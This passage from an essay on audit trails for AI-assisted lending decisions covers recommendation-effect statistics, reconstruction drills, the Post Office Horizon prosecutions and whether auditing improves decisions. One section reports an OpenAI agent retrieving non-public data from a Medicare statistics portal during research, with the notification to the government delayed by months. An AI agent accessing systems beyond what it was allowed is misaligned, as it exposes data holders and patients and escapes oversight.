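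The sample would also show how much recommendations matter in general. Take only applications for which the assistant recommends refusal, and suppose officers refuse 90 of every 100 when they can see the recommendation, but 30 of every 100 when the software hides it. At most 30 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, so at least

$$\frac{90-30}{90} \approx 67\%$$

of them depended on the recommendation. The share can't exceed 70 out of 90, or 78%, because officers would have granted only 70 of the loans without it. If nothing else distinguished the trader's application from the others, the recommendation probably made the difference at the bank. A collapse in turnover would make that less likely.

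The bank may already have weaker evidence in its files. If the assistant's recommendation changes at 600, the bank can compare officers' decisions on applicants who scored 595 to 599 with those who scored 600 to 604. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in their refusal rates suggests officers follow the assistant. But if the officers can see the score and know about the threshold, they may be following the threshold instead.

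None of this covers the agency's decision, which was equally necessary for the refusal. The investigator can still test that decision with an experiment, because the summary has survived. Other guarantee officers could receive the summary among ordinary files, half of them with the score of 540 and half with 610. If nearly all the officers shown 540 refuse the guarantee and nearly all those shown 610 grant it, the outdated score probably affected the agency's decision at 14:30, whatever had influenced the bank that morning.

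### Testing before anyone objects

The organisations could have discovered most of these gaps with a drill. Someone picks past decisions at random and gives the records to an outsider, who gets no help from the staff who made the decisions. The outsider has ten working days to establish which data the assistant used, which release produced the recommendation, who approved it, on what authority and in what order. The reconstruction fails if the outsider can't answer one of these questions or answers one incorrectly.

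Suppose the outsider succeeds with all 300 decisions in a sample. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, a perfect result would therefore occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this an upper limit of 1% with 95% confidence. When a sample has no failures, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

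| Decisions tested | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Reconstructing 300 decisions at two hours each would take one person 15 weeks. Testing 30 first would be more sensible, since a serious fault such as the vendor's early deletion would show up in almost every case.

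The calculation assumes that every decision had the same chance of selection. Sampling from the audit trail would miss decisions that were never recorded there, so the tester should sample from another source, such as the letters sent to applicants. Choosing ten days at random and testing 30 decisions from each would be easier, but one faulty server could affect a whole day's records, so the result would be much less reliable than one based on 300 decisions selected separately.

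The 1% upper limit on the failure rate also assumes that the outsider recognises every failure. The tester can check this by staging some applications with a known history, removing an entry from a few of them and seeing whether the outsider notices. If the outsider overlooks one failure in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

The test should also use decisions at least as old as those people complain about. A test of last week's loans would succeed using logs that the vendor will have deleted by the time anyone complains. For this loan, the test should have used decisions at least eight months old. Even then, the result applies only to the systems as they were, and a new supplier could make it irrelevant.

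The most important limitation is that people don't object to decisions at random. Suppose the bureau corrects a score between the two approvals in 1% of applications, and the organisations can't reconstruct any of those decisions. A random sample of 300 applications would still have a 4.9% chance of including none of them. The tester should therefore draw a separate sample of corrected scores, overrides and other awkward cases. If the organisations can reconstruct all 59 decisions in a sample of that size, the tester can have 95% confidence that the failure rate among such cases is below about 5%.

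### The Post Office and Horizon

In the British Post Office prosecutions, courts relied on the Post Office's records while Fujitsu held the evidence that those records were wrong. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting system used in post office branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office prosecuted people from 2000 until the autumn of 2013 using Horizon data as proof of actual losses. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

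Fujitsu held stored transaction data and a log of known errors, which could help show whether a fault had affected a branch. The Post Office could request transaction data from Fujitsu, though its contract limited the number of requests. Sub-postmasters had no such right, and the reports available in their branches often did not help them find the cause of a shortfall. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log even during the civil case that sub-postmasters later brought.

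In December 2019 the High Court ruled in that case, *Bates v Post Office*, that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It held that the Post Office had neither properly investigated Horizon's reliability nor disclosed what it knew, and that defendants could not have a fair trial where the case depended on Horizon data. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

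A tamper-evident log alone would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved the false shortfalls. The sub-postmasters needed the fault reports and the record of remote changes. The investigator of the trader's loan should likewise extend the hold to the vendor's error reports and support tickets, which may survive after the vendor has deleted its logs.

The law also made the missing evidence a bigger obstacle. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could use its output, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. Criminal courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025). A sub-postmaster would have had to find that evidence in records that Fujitsu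 held.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption. Computer Weekly quotes the justice minister Sarah Sackman as saying that a "no questions asked" approach to digital evidence can devastate people's lives. But the Ministry of Justice also warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. That is a fair objection to bringing back section 69 for every text message, but a weak one for a system whose supplier logs its errors. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and the Starmer government that launched it left office in 2026. It is unclear whether the presumption will change.

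The first volume of the Horizon inquiry's report found that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults, yet they kept presenting its figures as reliable when they prosecuted people (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* says the other five volumes were still incomplete in July 2026, so the inquiry's findings on Fujitsu's responsibility are not yet final. The chair has also said that he may no longer be able to assume that the current version of Horizon is much more robust than the early ones.

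### The Medicare portal

Unlike the trader, who knew there was a refusal to object to, the Australian government didn't know that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it retrieved non-public data on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

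OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Security researchers disputed whether the agent had needed to hack the portal at all, and outsiders could not settle that without the agent's logs. Neither side had released them as of 25 September, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026).

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 making reporting mandatory. Faster warning is possible, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, with real-time monitoring, it told New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. The loan organisations could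 put a deadline for such notices in their contracts, and a contact address that somebody monitors all day.

### Whether audit trails improve decisions

A trail might also make officers more careful, because they know that somebody may check their decisions. The evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of accountability. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that participants in a simulated flight experiment were less likely to rely too heavily on automated advice if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. A 2012 Cochrane review of 140 trials found that auditing health professionals' work and giving them the results improved compliance with recommended practice by a median of 4.3 percentage points. However, a randomised trial of body cameras with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC found no clear effect on complaints or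 the use of force.

None of these studies tested an audit trail for AI-assisted decisions, and Ojewale and colleagues did not measure whether theirs changed anyone's behaviour. The health trials suggest that feedback may matter more than recording, so a bank that files its approval records but never discusses them with officers shouldn't expect much improvement.

The bank could test this by planting errors, randomly choosing which officers receive monthly feedback from their approval records, and comparing how many errors each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% of errors caught, it would need about 290 planted errors in each group. If each officer receives 20 every ten weeks, each group needs at least 15 officers, and somewhat more because officers differ in skill.
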